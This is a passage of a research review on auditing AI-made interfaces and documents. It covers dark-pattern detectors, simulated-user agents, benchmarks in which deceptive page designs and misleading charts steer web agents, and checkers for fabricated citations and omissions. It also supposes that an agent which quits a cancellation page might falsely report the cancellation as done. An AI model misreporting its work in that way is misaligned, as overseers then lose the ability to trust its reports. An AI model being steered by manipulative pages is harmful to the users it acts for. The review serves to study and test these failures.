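Models can also detect a pattern at one step and miss it later. *DECEPTICON* (2025), which is mainly about web agents that fall for dark patterns, also had models look for the patterns at each step of a task. The models found the pattern at least once in 63% or more of the tasks, but they were right on only 32% to 71% of individual steps, depending on the model. An audit should therefore keep every detection from a run, not just the model's final verdict.

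### Coverage of the known types

Li and colleagues checked eight detectors against their 68 types. Together the tools covered 31 types, or 45.5%, and no single tool covered more than 15. The other 37 types, including privacy settings scattered over many screens, had no detector. An earlier version of the study, which Baroni and colleagues summarise, put coverage at 50% of 64 types. The researchers later added three tools, but coverage fell because the list of types had grown.

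Kocyigit and colleagues put the number of known types at more than 70. Newer detectors can recognise some types that the eight tools couldn't, but each evaluation covers only a small part of the list:

| Detector | What it examines | Types tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (BERT and RoBERTa) | Words on the page | 15 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| UIGuard | Screenshot | 11 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
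| DPGuard | Screenshot | 19 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| DeceptiLens (recalculated) | Screenshot and definitions | 13 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 agent | Whole process | 8 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The scores can't be used to rank the tools because their tasks differ. The text classifier labels a snippet, DeceptiLens answers a yes-or-no question about a given type of dark pattern, and DPGuard chooses from a long list of types.

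The missing types are often rare. Sun and colleagues' annotators found 14 types on the data brokers' sites, but the evaluation excluded six that appeared fewer than 20 times. DPGuard's list has 21 types, but its published scores omit two. One is "sneak into basket", which covers insurance added to the bill and had only seven examples in the collection. An auditor can still ask a language model about such a type, but has no measured recall to rely on if the model finds nothing.

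Covering the whole list may not be sensible either, because it includes infinite scrolling, customisation and pulling down a page to refresh it, which many users like. For a shop, it is more useful to check whether the audit covers the patterns that could make customers lose money or privacy. Li and colleagues mark 37 of the types this way.

### Experts and AI models judging each other's patterns

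If AI models both make and check interfaces, it matters whether they recognise human-made dark patterns as well as they recognise their own, and whether human experts recognise AI-made ones. In *UX experts vs. AI*, Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 produce 200 interface images in matched pairs, one with a dark pattern and one without. They took another 200 human-made images from the collection that AidUI's developers had assembled. Human experts judged the AI-made images, and AI models judged the human-made ones.

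Matched pairs of pages, one with a dark pattern and one without, are useful for testing evaluators. An evaluator who flags only the dark version has noticed the pattern, while one who flags both is probably reacting to the page's general style.

The crossed design makes it hard to compare experts with models directly. If the experts scored 80% and the models 70%, the experts might be better judges, or the AI-made patterns might be more obvious. To separate the two explanations, both groups would have to judge both sets of images. People would also need to check the labels for the AI-made images, which are correct only if GPT-4.1 drew what the researchers asked for.

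### Redesigning until the pattern is gone

A team that finds a dark pattern can ask a model for a new version. The wording of that request makes some difference. In the larger study, Chen and colleagues tried three instructions on six kinds of component, with 72 components per instruction:

| Instruction | Components with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| None (from the main study) | 54% |
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative patterns | 49% |
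| Follow six rules that define deception | 46% |
| Follow twelve rules based on human values | 39% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, and most of the improvement came from one model. With the human-values rules, the number of Gemini 2.5 Pro components with dark patterns fell from 22 of 36 to 11. For DeepSeek-V3, the number was 17 of 36 with or without the rules. A prompt that works for one model should therefore be retested on any other.

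In *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (2025), Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues reduced deceptive designs with a prompt that Chen and colleagues later adapted into a short instruction to avoid manipulation. If the first new version still contains a dark pattern, the team can ask for another.

Repeated redesign needs some way to decide when to stop. Suppose each attempt leaves a dark pattern in place with probability *q*, and the team accepts the first version that a detector passes. If the detector's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the share of accepted versions that still contain a pattern is:

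$$\frac{q(1-\text{recall})}{q(1-\text{recall})+(1-q)\times\text{specificity}}$$

With *q* at 0.39, the rate for the human-values rules, a detector with a recall of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.94 reduces the share of accepted interfaces that contain the pattern from 39% to 15%. But if the detector cannot detect the pattern, it is as likely to accept the first attempt as any other, and the share stays at 39% however many attempts the team allows.

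Each new version also has to go through the functional tests again, because a model can break the checkout while removing an insurance offer. Some dark patterns lie outside the page. A model can delete "Only 2 left", but if customers can cancel a membership only by phone, the company has to change how it handles cancellations.

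## Testing designs with simulated users

Most dark-pattern detectors inspect a page without using it, but whether the page harms anyone depends on what people do there. In a simulated-user test, AI agents use the site while role-playing as its users, and the auditor studies where they get stuck or end up with something the user wouldn't want. These tests can reveal both manipulation and accidental problems, such as a confusing form.

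### From persona to click

*UXAGENT* (2025) describes UXAgent, a system that runs these tests on real websites. The researcher writes one example persona, such as a mid-career marketing manager, and chooses a demographic mix. For each new persona, the system draws attributes such as gender and income from that mix and has a language model write a full description around them. It also gives the model a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example each time, which keeps the personas from all resembling the first.

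Every agent also gets a goal. In the main case study, 60 agents had to "buy a jacket" in a test shop that works much like Amazon. Each agent repeats three steps:

1. It reads a simplified text version of the page from top to bottom and records what it finds.
2. It updates its plan, using its persona, its goal and its memories.
3. It performs one action, such as clicking, typing, going back or closing the browser.

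A slower process runs alongside this loop, reflecting on recent events and adding stray thoughts to imitate a wandering mind. Both processes share one memory. Since it soon grows too long to reread, the agent retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

$$\text{score}=(w_{\text{imp}}\times\text{importance}+w_{\text{rel}}\times\text{relevance}+w_{\text{rec}}\times\text{recency})\times w_{\text{type}}$$

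Importance is how closely an entry relates to the agent's goal, so an advertisement should score low. Relevance is the entry's similarity to the current situation, and recency falls exponentially with time. The two processes use different weights *w*, and the fast one gives more weight to recent entries.

An agent can notice only what the simplified text includes. The text shows whether the insurance box is already ticked, but it omits the styling, so the agent can't tell that a bright "Protect my order" button is more prominent than the faint grey link for declining. Other systems also use screenshots, but these help only partly. Holter, Koh and colleagues (2026) report in *UXCascade* that their agents had trouble with subtle visual cues even with screenshots.

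Of the 60 agents, 45 bought a jacket. Sessions averaged about nine steps, at roughly eight seconds per step. The researcher receives logs of each agent's actions and reasoning and a replay of the session, and can then interview the agent in a chat window. The answers come from a model that has loaded the agent's persona and memories, so they may sound plausible without explaining why the agent clicked.

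### Turning logs into problems

With UXAgent, researchers have to find the problems in the logs themselves. When five user-experience researchers tried this, most noticed that non-binary agents bought less often. One checked the log and found an agent that had searched for a "unisex jacket", opened a women's jacket and left without buying anything, perhaps because the shop had few unisex products. Another suspected that stereotypes in the model were the cause. Both explanations are plausible, but only about 20 agents were non-binary, so the difference could also be due to chance. The researcher who checked the log had also started comparing agents called Jake with the others, although the names were random. A large set of simulated sessions will contain many patterns like these.

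UXCascade, the system by Holter and colleagues, automates more of this work. One model labels what each agent was trying to do at each step. Another looks for moments when an agent had difficulty, identifies the responsible part of the page and rates the problem's severity from 0 to 4. A designer can then edit the page and replay that step to see whether the agent behaves differently.

*AI Agents for Web Testing* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents WebProber, an AI agent that is given instructions about typical faults for the type of site it is testing. It explores the site through screenshots, and a model then reads the whole session and writes a bug report. On 120 academics' personal websites, it found 29 real problems, including a spring course with a "fall break" in its schedule. But 85% of its reports were false alarms, so a reviewer would have to check six or seven reports to find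 each real problem. Most of the false alarms came from problems with the automated browser. For example, it often couldn't open a PDF, and the agent reported this as a fault in the website.

A second agent can filter out some of these errors. Touir, Ktata and Soui, in *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, tested this on 45 prototype interfaces whose problems experts had labelled. A single agent had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.88 on violations of an international usability standard. A system with a supervising agent, which checked that the evidence existed and that the simulated user had stayed in character, raised precision to 0.91 but lowered recall to 0.85. Because these scores are measured against expert labels, they don't show how many of the problems real users would have had.

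### How agents compare with people

*UXAGENT* includes no quantitative comparison with human shoppers. *COGENT* (2026) observes that researchers in this field still focus less on whether agents behave like people than on whether they complete tasks. A few studies compare agents with people, but they measure different things.

Ye and colleagues manually inspected 80 of the personal websites and found 32 bugs. WebProber found 19 of these, a recall of 59%, although with so few bugs the true figure could be from about 42% to 74%. Most of the 13 bugs it missed were several pages deep, and it stopped exploring before it reached them. Others were on pages that it couldn't load properly.

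For UXCascade, the researchers planted 17 problems in a T-shirt shop and had ten people test it. Eight professionals then looked for problems, first unaided, then with the human testers' report and the agents' results separately, in varying order. They made 23 findings with the agents' results and 21 with the human report. Many of the problems they found were the same, but they found an incorrect progress meter only with the human report and an overcomplicated returns process only with the agents' results. One human tester also complained that "this promo code feels like a scam", a kind of reaction that the agents didn't convey.

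This comparison measured what professionals noticed when using each source, which may differ from what the testers and agents had found. The professionals had already found an average of 3.6 problems each on their own, so both sources could help only with the harder problems that remained.

*Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) tested a related method in which a model inspects screens as an expert would, without playing a user. The model found 73% and 77% of the problems in two apps, while five experts together found 57% and 63%. It was weaker on problems that span several screens, which a simulated user should be best suited to find.

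The largest comparison is by Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENT A/B*. They simulated an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different groups and compares the results. One thousand agents shopped on Amazon with either the existing list of search filters or a shorter one, while Amazon ran the same test on two million people. These are the averages per session for the existing design:

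| | People (1 million) | Agents (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products opened | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filters used | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |

The agents were much more goal-directed than the human participants, buying more often with fewer than half as many actions. Lu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the simulation can detect the effect of a design change. With the shorter filter list, 414 of 500 agents bought something, against 403 with the full list, a difference they report as statistically significant (a chi-square of 5.51). A standard test on these counts gives a chi-square of only about 0.8, which is far from significant. They also report that the change was in the same direction as in the human test, but a simulation with no predictive value would get the direction right half the time.

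*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) also found that a model completed more tasks than people, took better routes and reported fewer navigation problems. One reason may be that people forgot things along the way, whereas one version of the model could consult every earlier screen and action. Such a model can easily notice a price that rises between the first page and the last, so it may not be misled as a forgetful customer would be.

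But agents don't always take the shorter route. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers using a shopping assistant clicked more recommendations and wrote longer queries than real customers, who quickly narrowed their search to what mattered to them. Agents and people completed a similar share of tasks but chose the same product only 2% of the time.

In both kinds of study, the agents were more methodical than people. Research outside interface testing has found similar differences. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that real participants tended to settle for a good enough result, a tendency that had not appeared in the simulation. In customer-service conversations, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and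 that simulators often gave more specific information. The paper concludes that simulators create an "easy mode" for the system under test. A simulated visitor who reads everything and never loses patience probably makes a website test too easy in the same way.

### Can an agent's mistakes reveal manipulation?

If dark patterns trick agents as they trick people, an auditor could send agents through a site and flag any page where they act against their instructions. Two benchmarks have tested both agents and people, but their results differ on how similar the two groups are.

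*DECEPTICON* contains 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet on a site that adds a vase to the order. The dark patterns steered six agents in 60% to 79% of the generated tasks, averaging 71%, and steered 200 people in 31%. On the copies of real sites, they steered agents in 55% to 71% of tasks and people in 33%. The gap was especially large for obstruction, which steered agents 86% to 100% of the time and people 44% of the time.

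Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, instead inserted 123 dark patterns into 55 live websites and created 313 tasks around them. The 29 human participants thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of them believed that the patterns belonged to the sites. They avoided 67.5% of the patterns, while five agents avoided 62.4% to 68.3%. The next table shows how often the patterns succeeded in each benchmark, using the generated tasks from *DECEPTICON*:

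| Pattern | People, *DECEPTICON* | Agents, *DECEPTICON* | People, Guo and colleagues | Agents, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof, such as fake reviews | 18% | 60–94% | 9% | 6–7% |
| Forced action | 34% | 46–72% | 8% | 8–17% |
| All patterns in the benchmark | 31% | 60–79% | 32.5% | 32–38% |

People were caught about a third of the time in both benchmarks, but the results for agents depended heavily on the benchmark. GPT-5 was caught in 71% of tasks in one and 32% in the other, and it used different software to control the browser in each.

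The tasks may explain part of the gap. One *DECEPTICON* task asks for "the best Air Fryer", so an agent may treat a popularity claim as useful evidence. In *SusBench*, the claim might accompany an unrequested free trial, which is easier to refuse. *DECEPTICON* also ran an agent on each generated task and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. It did this for only one round, but that could still have favoured patterns that work on agents.

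Even the close match in *SusBench* doesn't show that agents and people fail on the same pages, because each group could fall for a different third of the patterns. Guo and colleagues did find a similar ranking of pattern types, with hidden information, preselected options and trick wording the hardest for both. No difference between people and an agent on a particular type was statistically significant, but with only about 35 tasks per type, the study could easily have missed large differences. For example, people avoided 44% of preselected options, while one agent avoided 13%.

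The agents' mistakes also depended on how they saw the page. Those that used only screenshots avoided about 66% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also read the page's code avoided at least 93%, probably because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to see. The screenshot agents avoided more of the disguised advertisements (84%, against 45% to 69% for the others). In some of these cases, the other agents had picked out the button but not the small "Advertisement" label above it.

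A more capable model is not necessarily a better stand-in for a person. In *DECEPTICON*, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 38.5% with the smallest Qwen-2.5-VL model to 73.7% with the largest. Extra reasoning also raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, the model closed a "SECURE IT NOW!" pop-up but later took it as a hint that the product was worth buying. An auditor who upgrades the agent therefore needs to measure its error rates again.

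Agents that are easier to mislead than people raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 cancellation pages would trap real customers, and an agent gets stuck on 9 of those and on 54 of the 90 harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, but only 9 of its 63 alarms are correct, a precision of 14%. Agents that are harder to mislead than people miss harmful pages because they get through ones that would trap a person. The same agent can make both errors on different design patterns.

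Neither benchmark measures the false-alarm rate of such a detector. The agents in *DECEPTICON* triggered no dark patterns on control pages, but those pages had no dark patterns to trigger. For example, an agent can't accidentally buy a preselected vase once it has been removed. A fairer test would include honest pages with similar features, such as a genuine deadline or a single "Are you sure?" screen.

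An auditor can test whether a suspicious page element influences simulated users by running the same agents on two versions of the page, with and without it. If their choices change, a person can then judge whether that influence is acceptable.

### A cancellation page that traps hurried readers

Suppose an AI model has built a membership site. Clicking "Cancel membership" opens an offer of a cheaper plan. Declining it leads to a page with the heading "We're sorry to see you go" and three long paragraphs about lost benefits. The membership ends only when the user clicks a small grey link at the bottom, "Complete cancellation", so anyone who reads just the heading and closes the page keeps paying.

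Suppose 10,000 members try to cancel each month, and 1,500 of them are in a hurry or find long texts difficult. If 40% of this group and 1% of the others leave the page before their cancellation is complete, 600 + 85 = 685 people a month, or 6.85%, remain members without meaning to.

An agent like UXAgent's reads the page to the end and receives a list of everything it can click, so it will nearly always find the link. Say it leaves too early in only 0.5% of sessions, whatever its persona. The chance that at least one person or agent falls into the trap is then:

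| Test | Chance of revealing the trap |
|---|---|
| 60 agents | 1 − 0.995^60 = 26% |
| 60 randomly chosen members | 1 − 0.9315^60 = 99% |
| 10 members who are hurried or struggle with long texts | 1 − 0.6^10 = 99% |

The team would need about 600 agents for a 95% chance. More varied personas wouldn't help if all the agents read the page the same way.

An agent told to act hurried may not behave like a hurried person. *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI* (Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between completing the task and playing the persona realistically. Touir and colleagues measured a persona inconsistency rate of 45% for their single agent, which might acknowledge a limitation and then act as though it didn't have one. Their supervised system reduced the rate to 0.8%. But the lower rate only shows that the agents followed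 their persona descriptions, which may leave out much of what a hurried or struggling reader does.

An auditor could make a simulated user skim by showing it only the headings and the most prominent buttons. The auditor would still have to watch real people to decide how much to hide.

An agent that closes the page too early may well report that it has cancelled the membership, so the simulation also needs a harm test that checks whether the membership is still active and the next payment is still due.

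A different agent might make the opposite mistake. Obstruction worked on the agents in *DECEPTICON* nearly every time, so similar agents might fail to cancel here. Their failure would correctly flag the design, but it would be weak evidence if they also failed on honest cancellation pages.

### Harms that short sessions miss

A simulated session usually ends when the agent buys something or gives up, but a real customer's regret may come much later. Someone who buys insurance may be content with it until the bank statement arrives. An auditor could ask the agent whether it regrets the purchase, but the agent hasn't lost any money, and its answer would be a guess about how its persona might feel.

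Habits also take time to form. Some participants in *SusBench* said that years of internet use had taught them to close pop-ups by reflex, which protects them from some tricks but exposes them to others. Guo and colleagues left out nagging, which works through repetition. Touir and colleagues acknowledge that short simulations are poor at assessing habits or how easily people learn an interface over time.

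Auditors can partly test some delayed effects. For example, they can move a test site's clock forward by a month and check whether a free trial turns into a paid subscription. The simulation won't show how many customers will have forgotten about the trial by then.

Security and privacy choices pose a similar problem. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) points out that people usually make these choices while trying to do something else, and that the choices protect against abstract or uncertain harms. An agent told to buy a jacket has no privacy of its own to protect, so whether it shares its phone number may reveal little about whether a worried customer would.

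Personas are also least reliable for some of the groups that most need protection. *SusBench* participants were 18 to 37 years old and well educated, but Guo and colleagues cite evidence that older and less educated people are more susceptible to dark patterns. The researchers suggest using agents as stand-ins only for people like their participants. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to simulate different groups of app users portrayed them with little nuance. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 per group, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable proxies.

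Defenders of the method mostly accept these limits. The UXAgent, UXCascade and AgentA/B papers all present their systems as complements to human testing. Designers told Holter and colleagues that a design may go through 10 to 20 or more versions, far too many to test each with people. Practitioners told Lu and colleagues that taking a feature from idea to final decision, including an A/B test, typically takes three months to over a year. Simulation also avoids exposing vulnerable people to a manipulative page to find out whether the manipulation works.

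This is a good argument for using agents to find problems early. Anyone can check a broken link or a failed cancellation, even if the agent that found it was unrealistic. It is a weaker argument for trusting a test that finds no problems, especially when the people likely to be harmed read less carefully than the agents do. Several of the professionals who tested UXCascade accepted the agents' findings at face value but double-checked the human testers' reports. A team that can afford ten human sessions should run the agents first, fix what they find, and then recruit people who are likely to struggle with the page.

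## Checking generated documents

A document does harm when a reader acts on it. A minister may fund a programme because a report cites a study that doesn't exist or overstates what a real one found. A patient may take too much of a drug because the leaflet leaves out a warning. A manager may close the wrong branch because a chart makes a small dip look like a collapse. All of these documents can read well and satisfy whoever ordered them. The only way to test a document is to compare it with something outside it, such as a source, a patient's record or a list of what it should contain, because an auditor can't run it like a program.

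### Two consultancy reports

The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report, which cost 1.6 million dollars, for a Canadian province on how to relieve its shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how the report cited several studies that don't exist and attached real researchers' names to them. The Independent, a local news outlet, exposed the references in November 2025. *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) adds that Deloitte helped the government write its response to the outlet's investigation.

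The second case is a KPMG report on companies' use of AI agents, which readers could rely on for about eight months after its publication in October 2025. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about them were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, analysed the report and found fabrications and mangled citations, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026).

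Similar stories followed about PwC in July (*PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*, The Irish Times, 2026), a Deloitte report for Western Australia in October (*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, Stanciuc, 2026) and Accenture in November (*Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, Cawley, 2026). These cases are probably a skewed sample of the errors in such reports, because some errors are easier to catch than others. A journalist can check in minutes whether a cited study exists, and a bank can recognize a false claim about how it uses AI. Outsiders are much less likely to notice that a report omits the one study that contradicts it.

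### From a paragraph to a verdict

Most automated checkers follow roughly the same four steps: split the text into claims, confirm that each cited source exists, retrieve it, and judge whether it supports the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built such a pipeline for AI-written reports with web links. Suppose a checker of this kind receives a leaflet with the following paragraph, in which the drug and both sources are invented:

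> Most adults can take 400 mg twice a day. In a trial of 600 patients, this dose relieved pain in 80% and caused no serious side effects (Moran and Lee, 2021). It is also safe with alcohol (Okafor, 2023).

The second sentence contains three claims: the trial had 600 patients, 80% of them got relief, and nobody had serious side effects. The checker has to replace "this dose" with "400 mg twice a day" so that the claim makes sense on its own. It also has to match claims to sources. Onweller and colleagues' parser applies a citation to any uncited sentences just before it, so the checker would check the recommended dose against Moran and Lee too.

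The checker then searches publication databases. It finds Moran and Lee's paper but not Okafor's, so it flags the claim about alcohol. That claim could still be true, and Okafor's paper could be real but missing from the databases.

Next, the checker tries to retrieve Moran and Lee's paper, but only the abstract is free. The abstract confirms the 600 patients and the 80% but doesn't mention side effects. The full paper reports two cases of serious bleeding.

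Finally, an AI judge compares each claim with the retrieved text. It accepts the two figures and marks the claim about side effects as unsupported. If the full paper had been retrieved, the judge would have marked that claim as false. A more lenient judge might accept the claim, assuming that an abstract would mention serious harm. The judge should also question the first sentence, since a trial of one dose doesn't show that most adults can take it.

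A wrong verdict can come from any of these steps, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show which. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 short claims through a checker based on one small model. In a small collection of texts chosen to contain the evidence, a single search found everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. The checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims it should have decided. In 33 of these cases the judge had the complete evidence, so more searching would not have fixed them. The judge declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and an automatic safeguard overruled its verdict in the other 18. But retrieval matters a great deal in realistic conditions, because the checker's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search the full collections.

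### Does the source exist?

Invented references have become more common even in journals. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found that about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. It couldn't establish that AI invented each of these references.

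Badalova and Mayr also tested five free checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the sound ones, so it did no better than chance (a Youden's J of about zero). That may be partly because its developer designed it for papers in one conference format.

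Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *CiteAudit*. They made 2,500 faulty references by altering real ones and collected another 467 from real manuscripts. A reference to a real paper also counts as faulty if it lists the wrong authors.

| Checker | Recall, planted faults | Recall, natural faults | Sound references flagged, planted set | Sound references flagged, natural set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
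| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 95% | 4% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 78% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 75% | 14% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 72% | 17% | 47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67% | 20% | 26% | 26% |

GPTZero catches the same share of planted and natural faults, which is why the paper treats the planted ones as a good imitation. But GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled on the natural set, and GPT-5.2, which had no false alarms on the planted set, flagged almost half of the sound references in the natural one. The sound references in the planted set came from official bibliographic records, which are tidier than what people type into manuscripts. An auditor who had tested GPT-5.2 only on planted faults would have expected every flag to be right, but about four in five were wrong on the natural set.

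Even CiteAudit's own system would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Another study that Badalova and Mayr summarise estimated the share of invented references in four collections of papers in 2025, and the highest estimate was 1.9%. At that rate, with 95% recall and 95% specificity, about three of every four flags would be false. That is manageable for one report with 50 references, since a person can look up the few that are flagged.

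### Does it support the claim?

A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write research reports and checked their links. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but its sources supported just 48% of the claims. When its limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. The unsupported claims include those the judge was unsure about, so many of them may be true.

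These figures depend on an AI judge, and studies disagree about which way such judges err. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report on 25 topics. One altered sentence called the Taylor series a finite sum, while the textbook it cited says it is infinite. Eight AI judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all plain contradictions. They were too strict with good citations, rejecting 18% to 47% of the claims the source supported.

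*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that an AI judge was too lenient compared with researchers who accepted a claim only if the sources supported every part of it. The two agreed on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers didn't, which comes to about a quarter of all claims. Planted errors usually contradict the source, whereas models writing freely may more often exaggerate slightly what a source says, which a judge can easily miss. For an audit of real documents, this study is a more relevant warning than tests with planted errors, though it covers fewer kinds of error.

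Some claims have no citation, and some cited sources are outdated, so a few checkers search the wider literature instead. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested several of these checkers on AI-written research reports. They published precision and recall for the supported claims, from which we can calculate how many unsupported claims each tool caught. GPT-Researcher accepted 99% of the supported claims but caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones. SAFE caught about 80% of the unsupported claims but rejected 59% of the supported ones. The paper's own tool, running on GPT-5, also caught about 80% and rejected only 8% of the supported claims.

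The ground truth in such studies is also unreliable. Huang and colleagues gave specialists with PhD-level training a set of claims to check and hid some with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed many errors. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers.

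Longer documents are harder to check. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), the F1 score for finding errors in financial documents fell from about 60% on short industry reports to 10% on bond prospectuses. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), general AI reviewers, which read a whole paper and look for any mistake, found 60% of planted errors. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), they found about half, but only 2.8% when given a large batch of papers at once. Checking one claim at a time avoids part of this problem but costs more.

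### Finding what is missing

A leaflet can endanger people with kidney disease by omitting a warning, even if every sentence in it passes all four steps. The checker splits off sentences that are in the leaflet and retrieves sources for them, so it can find a missing warning only if it has a list of what the leaflet should contain.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI judges detect missing facts, compared with added or altered ones, in clinical notes, which AI tools now draft from recordings of consultations. In three earlier audits that they cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues made a flawed copy of each complete note by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then gave AI judges the consultation transcript and one note at a time, and checked whether the flawed copy scored lower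 than the complete one.

Eight versions of the judge scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. In real use there is no complete copy for comparison, and none of the eight could reliably tell incomplete notes from complete ones. The judges had no extra reasoning time, which probably lowered their accuracy. The lead author works for Composo, whose own commercial judge did no better (52%).

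Telling the Composo judge explicitly to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, but the judge also flagged 12% of the complete notes. Changing the task helped more. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions that have definite answers, such as "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" One version, which uses separate calls for the list and the checks, caught 25% of incomplete notes and flagged 3% of complete ones. Another, which puts the whole procedure in a single prompt with more reasoning time, caught 37% and flagged 6%, but still missed nearly two-thirds of incomplete notes.

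A longer list of facts to check doesn't solve the problem, because each added fact is another chance of a false alarm. If a note should contain 38 facts and the checker has an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting each one missing, it will flag about 32% of complete notes (1 − 0.99^38). One method that Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 facts per consultation, many of them too minor to appear in any real note, and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. Someone therefore has to decide which facts matter. Two AI models grading the importance of the same facts barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18), but with written grading rules, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66.

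*OmitEHR* (2026) compares AI-written hospital summaries with the patient's record, and learns which facts matter from what clinicians included in past summaries. Clinicians who reviewed its findings without knowing their source confirmed omissions it had found. But a model trained this way may also learn to ignore whatever clinicians habitually leave out. Human-written documents are also unreliable references for checking generated ones. Fox and colleagues found that clinician-written notes averaged 11 significant discrepancies with the transcript in one public dataset and 7 in another.

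For documents without a patient record, *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves texts on the topic and extracts the facts a good answer should cover. A leaflet's author could do the same with the drug's official prescribing information, which should state the dose for people with kidney disease.

A checklist is simpler and often good enough. A hospital might require every leaflet to cover kidney disease, pregnancy, alcohol and other medicines. A checklist takes little effort to use, and different reviewers can apply it consistently, but like a harm test it covers only omissions that somebody anticipated. Comparing a document with a record can reveal missing facts that nobody thought to list, as long as the record contains them.

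### What a reader concludes

An auditor can also ask someone to make a decision using the document. For the leaflet, a volunteer might play a patient with kidney disease and say how many tablets they would take. If the answer is the full dose, the leaflet has failed, even if every sentence in it is true. An AI reader costs less, but it may supply the lower dose from its training data without indicating that the leaflet omits it. The auditor should at least require it to cite the sentence it relied on.

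Charts need this kind of test because they can mislead even when every number is correct. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that makes today's wildfire risk look low by combining old and modern records that aren't comparable.

The benchmark, from October 2026, contains 140 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the chart is honest or misleading. In each task, an AI agent reads a dashboard, chooses an action on a form and submits it. One option is right, one is what the distortion suggests, and one is irrelevant. Thirteen models completed an average of 77.4% of the tasks with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. When a model got a task right with the honest chart, it failed with the misleading one almost half the time. In 89% of those failures, it chose the action the distortion suggested, which is more often than random mistakes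 would produce.

A high score on honest charts did not guarantee a high score on misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on honest charts, at 87.1%, but scored 45.0% on misleading charts. The best score on misleading charts was 54.3%, from Claude Opus 4.8.

The 43.2% figure comes from agents that hadn't been asked to look for distortion, so it doesn't measure the recall of a chart checker. When Li and colleagues gave six of the models a general warning, the models' average success on misleading charts rose only from 40.8% to 45.6%, compared with 76.4% on honest ones. A dedicated checker that examines the axes and the underlying data might do much better, but the lack of an objection from an AI reader is weak evidence that a chart is fair.

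An auditor who has the data behind a chart can redraw it with plain axes and comparable figures, then show each version to a different group of readers and ask both groups the same question. If the groups' answers differ, the original needs changing, even if no reader noticed anything wrong with it.

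## How much AI reviewers catch

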